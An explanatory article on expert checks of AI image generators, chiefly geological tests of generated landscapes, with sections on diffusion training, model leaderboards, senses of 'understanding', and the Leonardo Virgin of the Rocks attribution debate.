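# Testing whether image generators understand what they draw: the geology of a landscape and other expert checks

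## Convincing images, correct images and the question of understanding

An image generator is an AI model that makes or edits an image from a text instruction, another image, or both. Many people accept the output of current generators as photographs, but specialists sometimes find things in it that could not exist, such as a bone with no joint to move it or a layer of rock that could not have got there. Researchers have begun to turn such expert inspection into scored tests, and the results have become part of a dispute over whether these models understand what they draw.

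Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a river winding through mountains in autumn, photograph". The picture shows yellow larches, low sun, fresh snow on the peaks, and a river that winds across a meadow and into the distance. A lay viewer, meaning someone without training in the field the image depicts, finds nothing wrong with it. A geologist notices that the river runs uphill. It climbs over a ridge between the meadow and the far valley and descends the other side, with the same width and calm surface all the way.

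Rivers can cross ridges. The Susquehanna crosses several Appalachian ridges north of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, through gaps it has cut down to its own level. A geologist would look for such a gap before calling the generated picture impossible, and the picture has none.

The picture has a plausible surface, meaning that it seems right to a viewer without specialist training, whether or not it obeys the rules of the field. But it breaks a domain rule, a constraint that a specialist field places on what can exist or on how the parts of a scene relate. The rule here is that a river's surface falls in the direction of flow. Domain validity is the extent to which an image satisfies the domain rules that apply to it. It is a matter of degree, because a landscape can obey twenty rules and break one. Which rules apply depends on the image. The rules for rivers do not apply to a picture of a dune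 field, and a floating mountain on the cover of a fantasy novel is not a mistake.

The landscape test checks whether geological processes could have formed the rocks, landforms and water in a generated landscape. It has no standard protocol. One tester might informally ask a geologist about a single picture, and another might score hundreds of pictures against a written list.

### How image generators work

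Most image generators learn by removing noise from pictures, a method called diffusion. During training, a program takes a captioned picture, adds random noise to it, and passes the result to a neural network, which has to output an estimate of the noise. In symbols, the noisy picture is

x_t = a_t · x_0 + b_t · ε

where x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and a_t falls and b_t rises as the noise level t goes up. The program then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c)‖², where ε̂ is the network's estimate and c is the caption. At low noise levels the network only has to clean up texture. At the highest levels almost nothing of the picture remains, and the estimate has to rest on what pictures with that caption usually look like.

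To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. It uses the network to estimate the noise in the image, removes part of that noise, and repeats these steps, often tens of times. A different random start gives a different picture, even with the same instruction.

The text steers each of those steps. A text encoder turns the instruction into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the network receives it along with the noisy picture. Many systems also exaggerate the text's influence. They run the network twice, with the instruction and without it, and push the estimate further in the direction of the difference:

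ε̂ = ε̂(without text) + w · [ε̂(with text) − ε̂(without text)]

A weight w above 1 tends to give pictures that follow the instruction more closely and vary less.

The University of Virginia's *Image generation guide* (2026) explains that most diffusion models work in a compressed "latent space" rather than on pixels, which saves computation. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains the network to move from noise to image along straight paths, so it needs fewer steps. Autoregressive models build an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word.

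In their standard form, none of these training objectives includes a term for where water flows. The error is a sum over the values that make up the picture. A network reduces it by learning whatever regularities help predict how pictures look. Rivers in photographs run downhill, so a network can learn this regularity, but how much of it a particular model has learned has to be tested.

Newer systems use a language model before they start drawing. According to Duke University's blog post *A new top banana* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 2 first uses a reasoning model from the GPT-5 series to break the instruction into parts and map where the objects should be. The model then works out the distances between objects so that they do not merge, and checks the spelling and placement of any text, before drawing starts. The post is not OpenAI's own description, so its details deserve some caution. It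 describes Google's Nano Banana models, by contrast, as high-speed pattern matchers. That contrast may be overdrawn, because Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page says those models are built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose AI model. However, a system can be built on such a model and still do no planning.

Planning of this sort could clearly help with the river, but a layout can set where the river and the ridge sit in the frame without setting the height of the ground between them. For example, the plan "river from lower left to upper right, ridge across the middle" describes the same faulty picture, in which the river crosses the ridge.

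### Which models lead, and at what

OpenAI's models hold the top three places on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, whose newest entries date from September 2026. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (1195 points) and GPT Image 2.5 Flare (1189) are too close to separate, and GPT Image 2 (1171) is third. They lead SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (1153), Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 (1148), Google's Nano Banana 2 (1124) and Meta's Muse Image (1112). OpenAI has since released a newer generation, GPT-Image-2.6, also in Sunburst and Flare versions. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on November 4, reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion images a week.

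The points are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. On the conventional scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their direct comparisons. Sunburst's modest 71-point lead over Nano Banana 2 therefore means it should win about 60 percent of their comparisons. Its 740-point lead over Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from October 2022, means it should win almost 99 percent.

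Voters choose the winner. Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, where Sunburst and Flare also come first, rests mainly on blind comparisons by recruited participants, with some older votes from the public. Arena, a rival site, also ranks models by anonymous voting. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image ranking in eleventh place in the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news summary. The summary warns that the votes reflect users' preferences and do not measure ability in any absolute sense. This matters a good deal for landscapes because, if most voters are lay viewers, a river that climbs a ridge may not lower a model's rank on either site.

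### Three questions about one picture

People who call a generated image "good" may mean that it looks real, that it matches the instruction, or that the thing it depicts could exist. An image can pass one of these tests and fail another.

The image of the river over the ridge looks real and includes the river, mountains and autumn setting specified in the prompt. Its only fault is that such a scene could not exist.

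Suppose a user requests an image of a braided river, which splits into many shallow channels around bars of gravel. The generator returns a photorealistic view of a single channel looping across a floodplain. The image looks real and the river could exist, but the image is wrong because it shows a meandering river instead of a braided one.

A sketch in flat colours, with a wobbly blue line running down a V-shaped valley to a lake, matches the instruction "a river flowing down a valley into a lake". A geologist may find no errors in it, even though nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

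Instructions can also make the questions conflict. If a user asks for a river flowing uphill, the picture can match the request only by breaking a domain rule, so marking it down for its geology would penalise the model for doing as the user asked. If a user asks for "a geologically accurate river valley", the domain rules are part of the instruction, and a picture with the river on the ridge fails on both counts. A fair landscape test therefore needs instructions that ask for an ordinary landscape and leave the geology to the model.

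Progress has been uneven across the three. The leading models produce images that look almost completely real, at least for the kinds of picture that people commission. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, reports that thirteen production professionals ranked GPT Image 2 above photographs overall, although it had no statistically clear advantage in direct comparisons. The panel was small, and Everypixel, the company that ran the study, sells image generation itself, but equalling photographs is still a demanding standard. On matching the instruction, Rebules reports that obvious faults, such as drawing four objects when the prompt asks for five, are now less common among the top models.

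It is harder to tell from any of this whether the depicted thing could exist. In *GeoR-Bench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of image editing in the earth sciences, FLUX.2 Pro had the highest image-quality score of 21 systems, but only 5.6 percent of its images met every criterion. Some of the failures were departures from the input picture rather than scientific errors, so the figure does not measure only scientific validity, but it is much lower than the quality score alone would suggest.

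### What "understanding" might mean

The claim that the model does not understand rivers could mean at least three things, and the river on the ridge may be evidence for one of them but not the others.

One sense of understanding is the ability to produce correct instances of a concept. A system understands the concept of a river in this sense if the rivers it draws run downhill, join in the direction of flow and end in a lake, a sea or some other place where water can go. This is the sense closest to the landscape test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, cites failures of this kind when he argues that image generators lack understanding.

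In another sense, a system understands rivers if it can answer questions about them correctly and make the right inferences, even if it cannot draw anything. For example, it can explain that the ribbon of water in the picture is impossible because the water would have to flow uphill, and predict that a landslide blocking the valley would create a lake behind the dam.

In the remaining sense, a system understands rivers if it represents internally how the parts of a scene depend on one another. Something in the network must stand for the height of the ground, and the course of the river must depend on it, so raising the ground in that representation should move the river. A network would fall short if a researcher could read out information about height from it but the network didn't use that information to draw its rivers.

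A person or program can understand in one of these senses but not in another. Many geologists cannot draw, and a landscape painter can get every river right from long observation without being able to explain any of them. A short computer program can take an elevation model, which is a grid of ground heights, and send water from each cell to its steepest downhill neighbour. This traces plausible river courses, and the grid explicitly tracks how water depends on height, but the program cannot answer questions about rivers. Someone who thinks the program understands nothing probably has the reasoning sense in mind, or requires more than one sense to apply at once.

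This separation matters in practice for newer image systems because they contain both a language model and a drawing stage. Such a system might explain clearly that water flows downhill and then draw a river along the top of a ridge. Whether it understands rivers depends on which sense of "understand" is meant, and perhaps on whether the question is about the whole system or one of its parts.

### Competence and performance

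A single bad picture may not show that an image generator lacks understanding, whichever sense of the word one prefers. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky set out the distinction in 1965, partly to stop slips of the tongue from counting as evidence about grammar. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows English. An image generator's competence is what it can do, and its performance is what it does on one occasion with one instruction.

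A few pictures can easily misrepresent what an image generator can do, because the random starting point changes the picture while the network stays the same. Suppose a model draws a valid river in 70 percent of attempts. Someone who asks for one picture has a 30 percent chance of seeing a failure, while someone who asks for three has a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of seeing only valid rivers. These two people could form opposite opinions of the same model.

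More pictures will settle the rate, but not what can be inferred from it about competence. For human speakers, there is rough agreement that fatigue, distraction and the limits of memory can interfere with performance without indicating a lack of competence. No such agreement exists for image generators. A vague instruction seems to count as interference, and perhaps an unlucky random start does too. But if a model gets the river right only when the user specifies that water must run downhill, it is unclear whether the user removed an obstacle or supplied the missing knowledge.

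A correct image can mislead in the same way. A model may draw the Merced River in Yosemite Valley correctly only because its training data contains many photographs of that view, and the same model may draw a river flowing over a ridge in a valley that nobody has photographed.

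## How a geologist reads a picture of a landscape

To read a picture of a landscape, real or invented, a geologist asks what process could have made each feature and whether those processes could have acted in the same place. Most of the rules come from gravity or the order of events. Water and loose rock move downhill, and a crack cannot break a layer that has not formed yet. Nearly all the rules have exceptions, so the geologist also has to know when a strange landscape is possible.

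### Water

*The Rivers That Science Says Shouldn't Exist* (2025), an article in the American Geophysical Union's magazine *Eos*, gives two rules besides the one that rivers run downhill. Rivers join as they go downstream, and they end in an ocean or a terminal lake, which has no outlet.

Perspective can make a correctly drawn river look as if it runs uphill. From a camera 50 metres above a flat plain, the ground lies about 27 degrees below the horizontal at a distance of 100 metres, 3 degrees at 1 kilometre and only 0.6 degrees at 5 kilometres. A level river therefore appears to rise through much of the lower half of the frame. It cannot rise past eye level, because everything above that line is higher than the camera. The clearest sign of an uphill river is water that disappears over a crest and continues in lower ground beyond it. Mountains often hide the horizon, and then the reader has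 to estimate eye level from shorelines or buildings. A generated picture also had no camera, so its perspective may be inconsistent.

Streams join because they drain into the same low ground. A stream can fork and stay forked only if two routes are almost equally low, and even then one branch usually cuts down faster, takes more of the water and leaves the other dry. A lake likewise rarely keeps a second outlet, because it fills until it spills over the lowest point of its rim, and the outflow cuts that point deeper. A mountain stream that divides above a hill and runs down a separate valley on each side breaks the rule that streams join as they flow downhill.

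Some forks are normal, though. On a delta, or where a river leaves a canyon and drops its gravel, the river blocks its own channel with sediment and breaks out along a new one. Braided rivers also fork, but their channels soon rejoin. Marking every fork as an error would mean rejecting accurate pictures of many rivers in Alaska and New Zealand.

### Valleys

A river cuts only the strip of ground beneath it. Rain, frost and landslides widen the valley by bringing down its sides. In mountains this usually gives a V-shaped profile, with spurs of high ground reaching in from alternate sides as the river winds.

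A large valley glacier can be hundreds of metres thick, and it grinds down the valley floor and lower walls at the same time. It cuts off the ends of the spurs and leaves a broad, steep-sided trough, closer to a U than a V. Smaller glaciers in the side valleys cut less deeply, so after the ice melts, those valleys end high on the wall of the trough, often in a waterfall.

A smooth, wide trough with sharp spurs interlocking across its floor is suspicious, because ice thick enough to carve the trough should have removed the spurs. This is a fairly weak check. A trough need not contain a glacier today, since ice-age glaciers have vanished from many ranges. Rivers can also change a valley's shape, either by cutting a V into a trough's floor after the ice melts or by filling a V-shaped valley with gravel until its floor is flat.

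### Layers and faults

Sediment usually settles in nearly horizontal layers. Later movements can tilt or fold them, but neighbouring layers move together. Where a gully cuts through a cliff, each layer should continue on the far side along roughly the same straight line. Errors include a layer that suddenly thickens from two metres to eight, and a tilt that reverses at the gully with no fold or fault to explain it. A gradual change in thickness is less of a problem, because many real layers thin out sideways.

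The angle of view matters here. Suppose layers slope at a true angle δ, and a vertical cliff face makes an angle β with the strike, the direction of a horizontal line drawn on a layer. The slope seen on the cliff, α, follows from

tan α = tan δ × sin β

Layers that slope at 40 degrees show their full slope on a face at right angles to the strike. They appear to slope at only 16 degrees on a face 20 degrees from the strike, and look level on a face parallel to it. Their apparent thickness also changes, as explained in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lab 4* (2005), a set of teaching notes on structural geology. A layer 10 metres thick with the same 40-degree slope occupies about 13 metres of height on the face parallel to the strike. A change of tilt at the corner of a cliff may therefore be correct, and drawing the same tilt on both faces can be a mistake.

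A fault is a fracture along which the rock on one side has slid past the rock on the other. The movement displaces everything already there. If the layers above and below a bed of sandstone stop at the fracture and resume two metres lower on the other side, the sandstone has to do the same. If it runs straight through instead, no sequence of events could have produced the cliff.

Offsets along a fault need not be the same size. They shrink towards the end of the fault, and if the fault moved while sediment was still collecting, the older layers have larger offsets. Layers that settled after the movement stopped lie unbroken across the top. If the two sides slid horizontally past each other, flat layers may show no offset. So the reader has to find a history that fits the whole pattern, because a missing offset in one place is not enough to judge the picture.

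Students make these mistakes as well. In the solutions to a set of MIT OpenCourseWare exercises, the marker criticises a cross-section in which the boundary between Jurassic and Cretaceous rocks is an ordinary contact between layers in one place and a fault in another, where it cuts down into older rock. The marker suspects that the cross-section would also fail a more laborious geometrical test, but adds that "it hardly seems worth the bother to even try". Measuring a generated picture is likewise unnecessary if it contains a visible contradiction.

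### Debris, sediment and plants

Loose rock falls and collects below the cliff it came from, so the rubble and the cliff are made of the same rock. This rubble, called scree or talus, rarely forms a slope much steeper than 35 to 40 degrees, and it often spreads in cones from the foot of gullies, which funnel the falling stones. A cone of white rubble beneath an unbroken black cliff needs another explanation, as does a heap of scree on a ridge with nothing above it. Glaciers are sometimes the explanation, because they carry boulders long distances, occasionally uphill, and have left blocks of granite on limestone.

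The size of the sediment should match the speed of the water. Steep, fast streams sweep away sand and leave cobbles and boulders, while slow rivers deposit sand and mud. Among streams that drain areas of similar size, those with coarser beds tend to have steeper channels. Stones also become smaller and rounder as they travel. A torrent over soft mud would be odd, as would a slow lowland river lined with fresh, angular boulders, unless a nearby cliff could have dropped them.

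Plants and climate have to fit the landforms and each other. Trees thin out near the altitude where summers become too cold for them, and roots need soil or cracked rock. A hasty reader is most likely to be wrong on this check, because real combinations can look wrong. On the west coast of New Zealand's South Island, heavy snowfall feeds glaciers that descend almost to temperate rainforest, so tree ferns grow close to the ice, which looks absurd to most Europeans.

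### What one photograph can settle

Several of these rules concern heights, true angles or rock inside the hill, none of which a photograph records directly.

| Check | Visible in one photograph | When more is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers run downhill | A river that crosses a ridge | An elevation model, for gentle slopes |
| Streams join | A fork on clearly sloping ground | An elevation model, where the direction of flow is unclear |
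| Valley shape | The general profile, cut-off spurs, high side valleys | An elevation model, for a measured profile |
| Layer tilt and thickness | Breaks in continuity along one cliff | A second cliff face or a cross-section, for true values |
| Fault offsets | One layer that escapes an offset its neighbours share | A cross-section, for the amount and direction of movement |
| Debris below its source | Position, colour and obvious oversteepening | An elevation model, for the exact slope |
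| Sediment, plants and climate | Gross mismatches | The scale, location and altitude of the scene |

A geologist could look up the heights missing from a photograph of a real place, but most generated pictures don't show a real place. Software can estimate an elevation model from the image, but if the river runs uphill in that model, the error may be in the estimate rather than the picture. It seems fairer to leave a rule that depends on these heights unscored than to count it as passed or failed.

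### Impossible, improbable and rare scenes

A pictured landscape is impossible if no sequence of events could produce it. Examples are the river on the ridge and the sandstone bed that crosses a fault without being offset. One such error shows that the scene could not exist, however good the rest looks.

Other pictures combine features that are each normal but rarely occur together, such as a glacial trough with saguaro cacti along its floor. Saguaros grow in the Sonoran Desert, where prolonged frost is rare, and glaciers did not carve the valleys they grow in. The scene is physically possible, because a climate can warm after the ice has gone, but a geologist would doubt that it exists anywhere on Earth.

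Judging combinations of features takes care because many features occur together. Suppose that one mountain valley in ten has a trough shape, one in ten has cut-off spurs and one in ten has side valleys ending high on its walls. Because a glacier makes all three, the share of valleys with all three must be much closer to one in ten than to the one in a thousand expected if the features were independent. Someone who multiplied the rates would wrongly reject an ordinary glacial valley as too unlikely.

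Some real landscapes break a textbook rule. In southern Venezuela, the Casiquiare River leaves the Orinoco, runs for hundreds of kilometres through rainforest and joins the Rio Negro, a tributary of the Amazon, connecting the two largest river basins in South America. According to NASA's *When Rivers Take a Weird Turn* (2025), it takes about a quarter of the Orinoco's flow. Eos reports that its slope is less than 0.009 percent, or 9 centimetres per kilometre.

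The Casiquiare is hard to score from a picture. From above, the fork looks like an ordinary place where a smaller river joins a larger one, and NASA warns that a viewer might well assume that the Casiquiare feeds the Orinoco. It actually carries water away from the Orinoco, so the picture seems to obey the rule about joining only because the viewer has the flow backwards. Heights would reveal the mistake, but a program that always sends water to the steepest downhill neighbour can never split a river, so it could not reproduce the Casiquiare even from a perfect elevation model.

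Such rivers are uncommon, but geologists can explain many of them. *Unusual Drainages of the Americas* (Sowby and Siegel, 2024) describes nine odd rivers and lakes, most of them on flat land or on saddles, the low points between two summits. They include Wyoming's North Two Ocean Creek, which sends water to both the Atlantic and the Pacific. *Global Occurrences, Processes, and Implications of Natural Fluvial Connections across Watersheds* (Guo, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) compiles 31 documented links between river basins worldwide. Some are an intermediate stage of river piracy, in which one river captures another's water, and others formed where a channel broke out across its own sediment. A reader who sees a lasting split can therefore check whether the picture shows the conditions that make one possible. A split is believable on a nearly flat floodplain, but probably not halfway down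 a steep mountainside.

The judgement also depends on how often a feature appears. If a generator drew a river dividing between two basins in 15 of 100 ordinary landscapes, that rate would be too high to be realistic, even though each picture might be defensible on its own. Statistics on whole river networks, covered in a later section, can detect this kind of error.

*I Asked GPT to Generate Seismic Lines* (The Geoscientist Blog, 2025) describes an informal trial in which a geoscientist gave an image generator a sketch of a basin formed by stretching and asked for a seismic section. A seismic section is an image of buried layers built from sound echoes. The results looked convincing at a glance, but some combined structures made by stretching with ones made by squeezing in ways the geoscientist judged mechanically impossible.

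That verdict may be right, but the combination alone does not prove it. Butler, Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting structural geometry in fold-thrust belts*, describe French Alpine limestone that contains both kinds of fault. Stretching broke the rock first, and millions of years later squeezing produced new faults, some along the old breaks. A careful reader would therefore check whether the generated structures could have formed one after the other.

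### Restoring a folded section

Geologists have a formal way to ask that question of a cross-section, a drawing of the rocks in a vertical slice through the ground. They undo the folding and faulting on paper and see whether the layers return to a sensible arrangement. C. D. A. Dahlstrom set out the method in a 1969 paper on balanced cross-sections, using examples from the foothills of the Canadian Rockies. If rock keeps its volume, no rock moves into or out of the slice, and a layer keeps its thickness, then the layer must also keep its length. Folding can crumple it into a narrower space, but straightening it should recover the original length.

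In 1983 the structural geologist David Elliott distinguished two requirements for a balanced cross-section. It must be viable, meaning that it can be restored to its unstrained state, and admissible, meaning that it uses the kinds of structure geologists see in the area, for instance in cliffs and road cuts. A section with folds that straighten out perfectly but look like nothing in the region is viable but not admissible.

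Suppose a drawing shows two neighbouring beds folded between the same two pin lines. A pin line is a reference line in rock where the beds have not slipped past each other, and it fixes where to start and stop measuring. A geologist traces each bed around its bends. The upper bed measures 12.0 kilometres and the one below it 10.5 kilometres, and the drawing shows no fault or slip surface between them. Both beds once covered the same stretch of ground, so their lengths should agree, but

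12.0 km − 10.5 km = 1.5 km

The gap is 12.5 percent of the longer bed's length. MIT OpenCourseWare allows students an error of 5 to 10 percent, so the section fails as drawn.

A second calculation makes the trouble easier to see. Suppose the two pin lines now stand 9.0 kilometres apart. The notes define shortening as the change in length divided by the original length, which gives

upper bed: (9.0 − 12.0) / 12.0 = −25 percent

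lower bed: (9.0 − 10.5) / 10.5 = −14 percent

The same folding would have had to shorten one bed by a quarter and the bed touching it by a seventh, with nothing between them to absorb the difference.

The geologist can now look for what is missing from the drawing. A slip surface between the beds might have let the upper one slide in from outside the section. A hidden fault might have stacked 1.5 kilometres of the lower bed on top of itself. Or the lower bed might have thickened as it shortened, which the geologist can check by comparing areas. If the bed was originally 12.0 kilometres long and 200 metres thick, its area in the section was 2.4 square kilometres. At a length of 10.5 kilometres, it would have to be about 229 metres thick to keep that area. If the drawing still shows 200 metres, thickening cannot explain the difference in length.

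The test does not need a scale because it compares lengths. The beds in a generated diagram might measure 1,200 and 1,050 pixels, and the result would be the same. The test would rarely work on a generated photograph, because the cliff would have to be flat, face the viewer, cut straight across the fold and show undisturbed rock at both ends.

A cross section that passes the balancing test may still be wrong about the ground. CSEG Recorder's *Evaluation of Foothills Natural Gas Plays Using 2D Balanced Cross Sections*, an article for exploration geophysicists, credits balancing with reducing risk and making gas wells in the foothills more profitable. Butler and colleagues are less confident, particularly about the few standard fold shapes that many sections rely on. They report on 30 wells in northeastern British Columbia that companies had to redirect underground between 1978 and 1998. In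 43 percent of these, the original hole had missed its target because the steep front of the fold was not where the drillers expected. The sample includes only redirected wells, so it cannot give an overall failure rate. Boyer (2014), in *Rethinking Cross-Section Balancing*, suggests that balancing may be more useful for generating alternative interpretations than for judging whether a section is valid.

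This objection matters a great deal to anyone about to drill, but much less to someone running a landscape test. A driller needs to know which of several possible structures is underground. A generated hill has no real interior, and the test only checks whether such a hill could have formed.

### Leonardo's rocks

The best-documented attempt to infer a painter's knowledge from painted rocks concerns Leonardo da Vinci's *Virgin of the Rocks*, which survives in two versions. The version in the Louvre in Paris dates from about 1483 to 1485, and the one in the National Gallery in London dates from the 1490s, with a final period of work between 1506 and 1508. Both show the Virgin, an angel and two infants sitting in front of a rocky grotto.

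In 1996 the geologist Ann Pizzorusso argued that Leonardo did not paint the rocks in the London version of the Virgin of the Rocks. She read the grotto in the Paris version as sandstone with a sill running through it. A sill is a sheet of once-molten rock that forced its way between existing layers. She identified this one as diabase, a hard, dark rock that shrinks as it cools and cracks into upright columns. Pizzorusso found such cracks above the Virgin's head and identified a horizontal seam below them as the base of the sill. The sandstone above and below the sill has weathered into rounded shapes, while the diabase has kept its sharp edges. Plants grow only on the sandstone, where it has crumbled enough to hold roots.

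She found no such order in the London painting. The rock does not change where the sill should be, and the vertical cracks continue upwards unbroken. The foreground looks more like massive limestone than finely layered sandstone. The water in the background resembles a fjord, which Italy does not have, or a glacial lake with walls too steep for Lombardy. She thought it unlikely that one person had painted both sets of rocks.

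Pizzorusso used several of the checks described above, and their results agreed, which makes her reading more persuasive than an objection to a single crack would be. But nobody can take a sample from a painted cliff, so her names for the rocks depend on how the brushwork resembles stone.

Carmen Bambach, a specialist at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, had doubted the London picture on different grounds. In 2003 she suggested that Giovan Ambrogio de Predis, one of Leonardo's partners in the commission, had copied it from the Paris version. Two years later the National Gallery examined the panel with infrared light, which can pass through paint and reveal drawing underneath. *Leonardo underdrawings revealed, putting the authenticity of the Virgin of the rocks beyond dispute* (Bailey, 2005) reports that the curator Luke Syson and the conservator Rachel Billinge found two drawings beneath the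 surface. The first was for a quite different composition, which the artist had abandoned and covered with primer. Syson and Billinge judged it "entirely autograph", meaning by Leonardo himself, and dated it to around 1493. The second was close to the finished picture and partly "sketchy and spontaneous".

The abandoned design is strong evidence that the painter was not a mere copyist, who would have had little reason to begin a different picture. It bears less directly on Pizzorusso's claim, because Leonardo could have drawn the composition and left an assistant to paint the rocks. Bailey (2009) later reported in *Cleaning shows that London's Virgin of the Rocks is nearly all by...* that removing old varnish revealed that Leonardo had painted the landscape, which specialists had previously attributed to his studio.

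The National Gallery's own research, published in its *Technical Bulletin* (2011), offers a reason why he might have painted it less carefully. It describes the picture's finish as very uneven. The blue sky between the rocks at upper right was blocked in rather crudely, probably during the last campaign of painting. Part of the Virgin's finished robe is covered by brown paint whose composition matches paint from parts of the grotto. The researchers attribute such passages to an artist who never resolved them, and rule out later restoration.

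The National Gallery also believes that Leonardo had different aims the second time. In its account of later scans, it explains that he used the London version to explore new lighting effects, based on his study of optics and human vision. The Gallery's online tour of the painting, *Leonardo*, compares the mountains around the supposed fjord to his native Tuscany.

The argument continued. The art historian Charles Hope, quoted in Art History News' *'The Wrong Leonardo'* (2012), objected that Renaissance artists hardly ever made two nearly identical versions of one altarpiece. According to Hyperallergic's *Citing Dubious Flora, Scholar Casts Doubt on National Gallery's Prized Leonardo Painting*, the horticulturalist Grimshaw agreed with Pizzorusso about the plants, finding the daffodil's flowers acceptable but the rest of the plant wrong. Pizzorusso (2017) repeated her original case in *Leonardo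 da Vinci's Geology*, again arguing that one painter was unlikely to have produced both sets of rocks.

That inference depends on how often someone who understands rocks paints them badly, so Pizzorusso could be right about the geology and still be wrong about the painter. Suppose, for illustration, that the other evidence favours Leonardo by nine to one, and that an assistant would produce rocks like these 70 percent of the time and Leonardo only 10 percent. The rocks would then reduce the odds to nine to seven, barely in Leonardo's favour. If he was working in haste and cared mainly about the light, his 10 percent might be 50 percent, and the odds would still be more than six to one in his favour.

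Nobody can measure these percentages for Leonardo, who left only about twenty paintings, but a tester can at least ask an image generator for another hundred landscapes and count the failures.

Accurately painted rocks also don't prove that the painter understood geology. A skilled painter could have copied a real outcrop, including its columns, without knowing why diabase cracks. Leonardo's notebooks are better evidence that he understood rocks, because in them he reasoned about erosion, fossils and moving water. The notebook richest in geology, the Codex Leicester, dates mostly from about 1506 to 1510. That is two decades after the Paris picture and around the time he finished the London one, so if the Gallery is right, he painted the less accurate rocks when he knew more geology.

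## What image models learn from pictures and what they miss

A diffusion model learns about rivers from captioned pictures, whereas Leonardo could watch a river undercut its bank. The model is trained only to remove noise from those pictures. Learning the texture of water reduces its training error quickly, but the error falls very little when it learns that a river can't flow out of a wood higher than it flowed in.

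### What the training error rewards

The training error adds up the squared errors over every value in the picture. Suppose a training photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels shows a river passing through a ridge in a gap of 60 by 40 pixels, about 0.2 percent of the frame. If a network predicts solid rock there and gets everything else right, it makes large errors on only 2,400 pixels. Getting the texture of a forest slightly wrong produces small errors on perhaps half a million pixels, which can easily add up to more than the error from the missing gap.

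Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also predict each other well, so when the noise is light, distant parts of the picture, such as the other side of a valley, add almost nothing to the estimate. When the noise is heavy, the whole layout matters, but only for estimating broad areas of light and dark. Training therefore rewards learning some long-range structure, but mostly coarse structure.

The lowest possible error has an exact solution. Leaving captions aside, the best estimate of the original behind a noisy picture x is a weighted average of all the training pictures y_1, y_2 and so on:

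x̂_0 = Σ w_i · y_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x − a_t · y_i‖² / (2 · b_t²))

Training pictures that resemble x get more weight. As the noise level falls, b_t shrinks and nearly all the weight goes to the closest match. If two training pictures lie at squared distances of 10 and 14 from x, the nearer one gets 62 percent of the weight when b_t is 2 and more than 99.9 percent when b_t is 0.5.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a network with the lowest possible error would end every run with a copy of a training picture. If its training pictures were all photographs of real places, it would pass any landscape test, because every valley it drew would exist, but it would be useless as an image generator. New pictures come from networks that fall short of this ideal, and those pictures can include impossible rivers.

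### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli asked how networks fall short yet still produce sensible pictures. They studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the picture. Such a network is local if its estimate for a pixel depends only on a window around that pixel. It is equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch of water the same way anywhere in the frame.

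They then derived the best possible denoiser under both restrictions. It is again a weighted average, but it compares windows instead of whole pictures:

x̂_0 at one pixel = Σ w_p · c_p, with w_p proportional to exp(−‖x_window − a_t · p‖² / (2 · b_t²))

Here p runs over every window-sized patch at any position in the training pictures, and c_p is the colour at the patch's centre. Two distant pixels can now match patches from different photographs. Once the noise has gone, each pixel has the central colour of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. The result is a mosaic in which every patch is consistent with its immediate neighbours.

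The smallest example in the paper has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 by 3 pixels. An output counts as consistent if every pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels in its window. A picture that is black on the left and white on the right is consistent, even though neither training picture contained both colours. A black pixel on the boundary, for example, has six black pixels and three white ones in its window.

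To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their equations and several trained networks the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The networks had learned from handwritten digits, items of clothing, small photographs of objects, or faces. The median r² was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 would mean that the equations predicted every pixel exactly. The equations needed one measurement from the trained networks, the width of the window at each stage of denoising. The window started wide and shrank to less than about 5 pixels.

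The equations also reproduced the networks' mistakes. Some networks drew trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the equations produced the same garments from the same noise. With a 5-pixel window, the calculation that forms one leg doesn't take into account how many legs are forming elsewhere.

These were small networks drawing pictures about 32 pixels wide. The theory doesn't cover text instructions, the compressed latent space, or self-attention, a component of most large generators that lets every position in a picture use information from every other. For one network with self-attention, the unmodified equations reached a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying formula. In many of those pictures, the network seemed to turn the mosaic that the equations predicted into a coherent object. *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (2025) extends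 the theory to attention and predicts this tendency towards pictures that are consistent as a whole.

The physicist Giulio Biroli, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), called the work "a very important part of the story" but not all of it. That seems right. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) found locality in SDXL, a larger and widely used text-to-image model, particularly when little noise remained. According to *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, a talk on the same theory, the equations also predict the output of more powerful models early in their training, so those models may learn long-range consistency late.

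### A river that changes level

Suppose a generated river crosses the frame from left to right at a constant distance from the camera. Its surface should stay at nearly the same height in the picture. A clump of trees 120 pixels wide hides the middle stretch, and the water to the right of them is 40 pixels higher than the water to the left. A waterfall behind the trees could explain the difference, but it would churn the water at its foot, and the water is glassy on both sides.

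Under the patch theory, nothing has gone wrong. Windows on the left and right contain calm water and a believable bank, and windows in the middle contain trunks and leaves. The mismatch between the two stretches of water appears only in a window wider than the clump, which includes them both.

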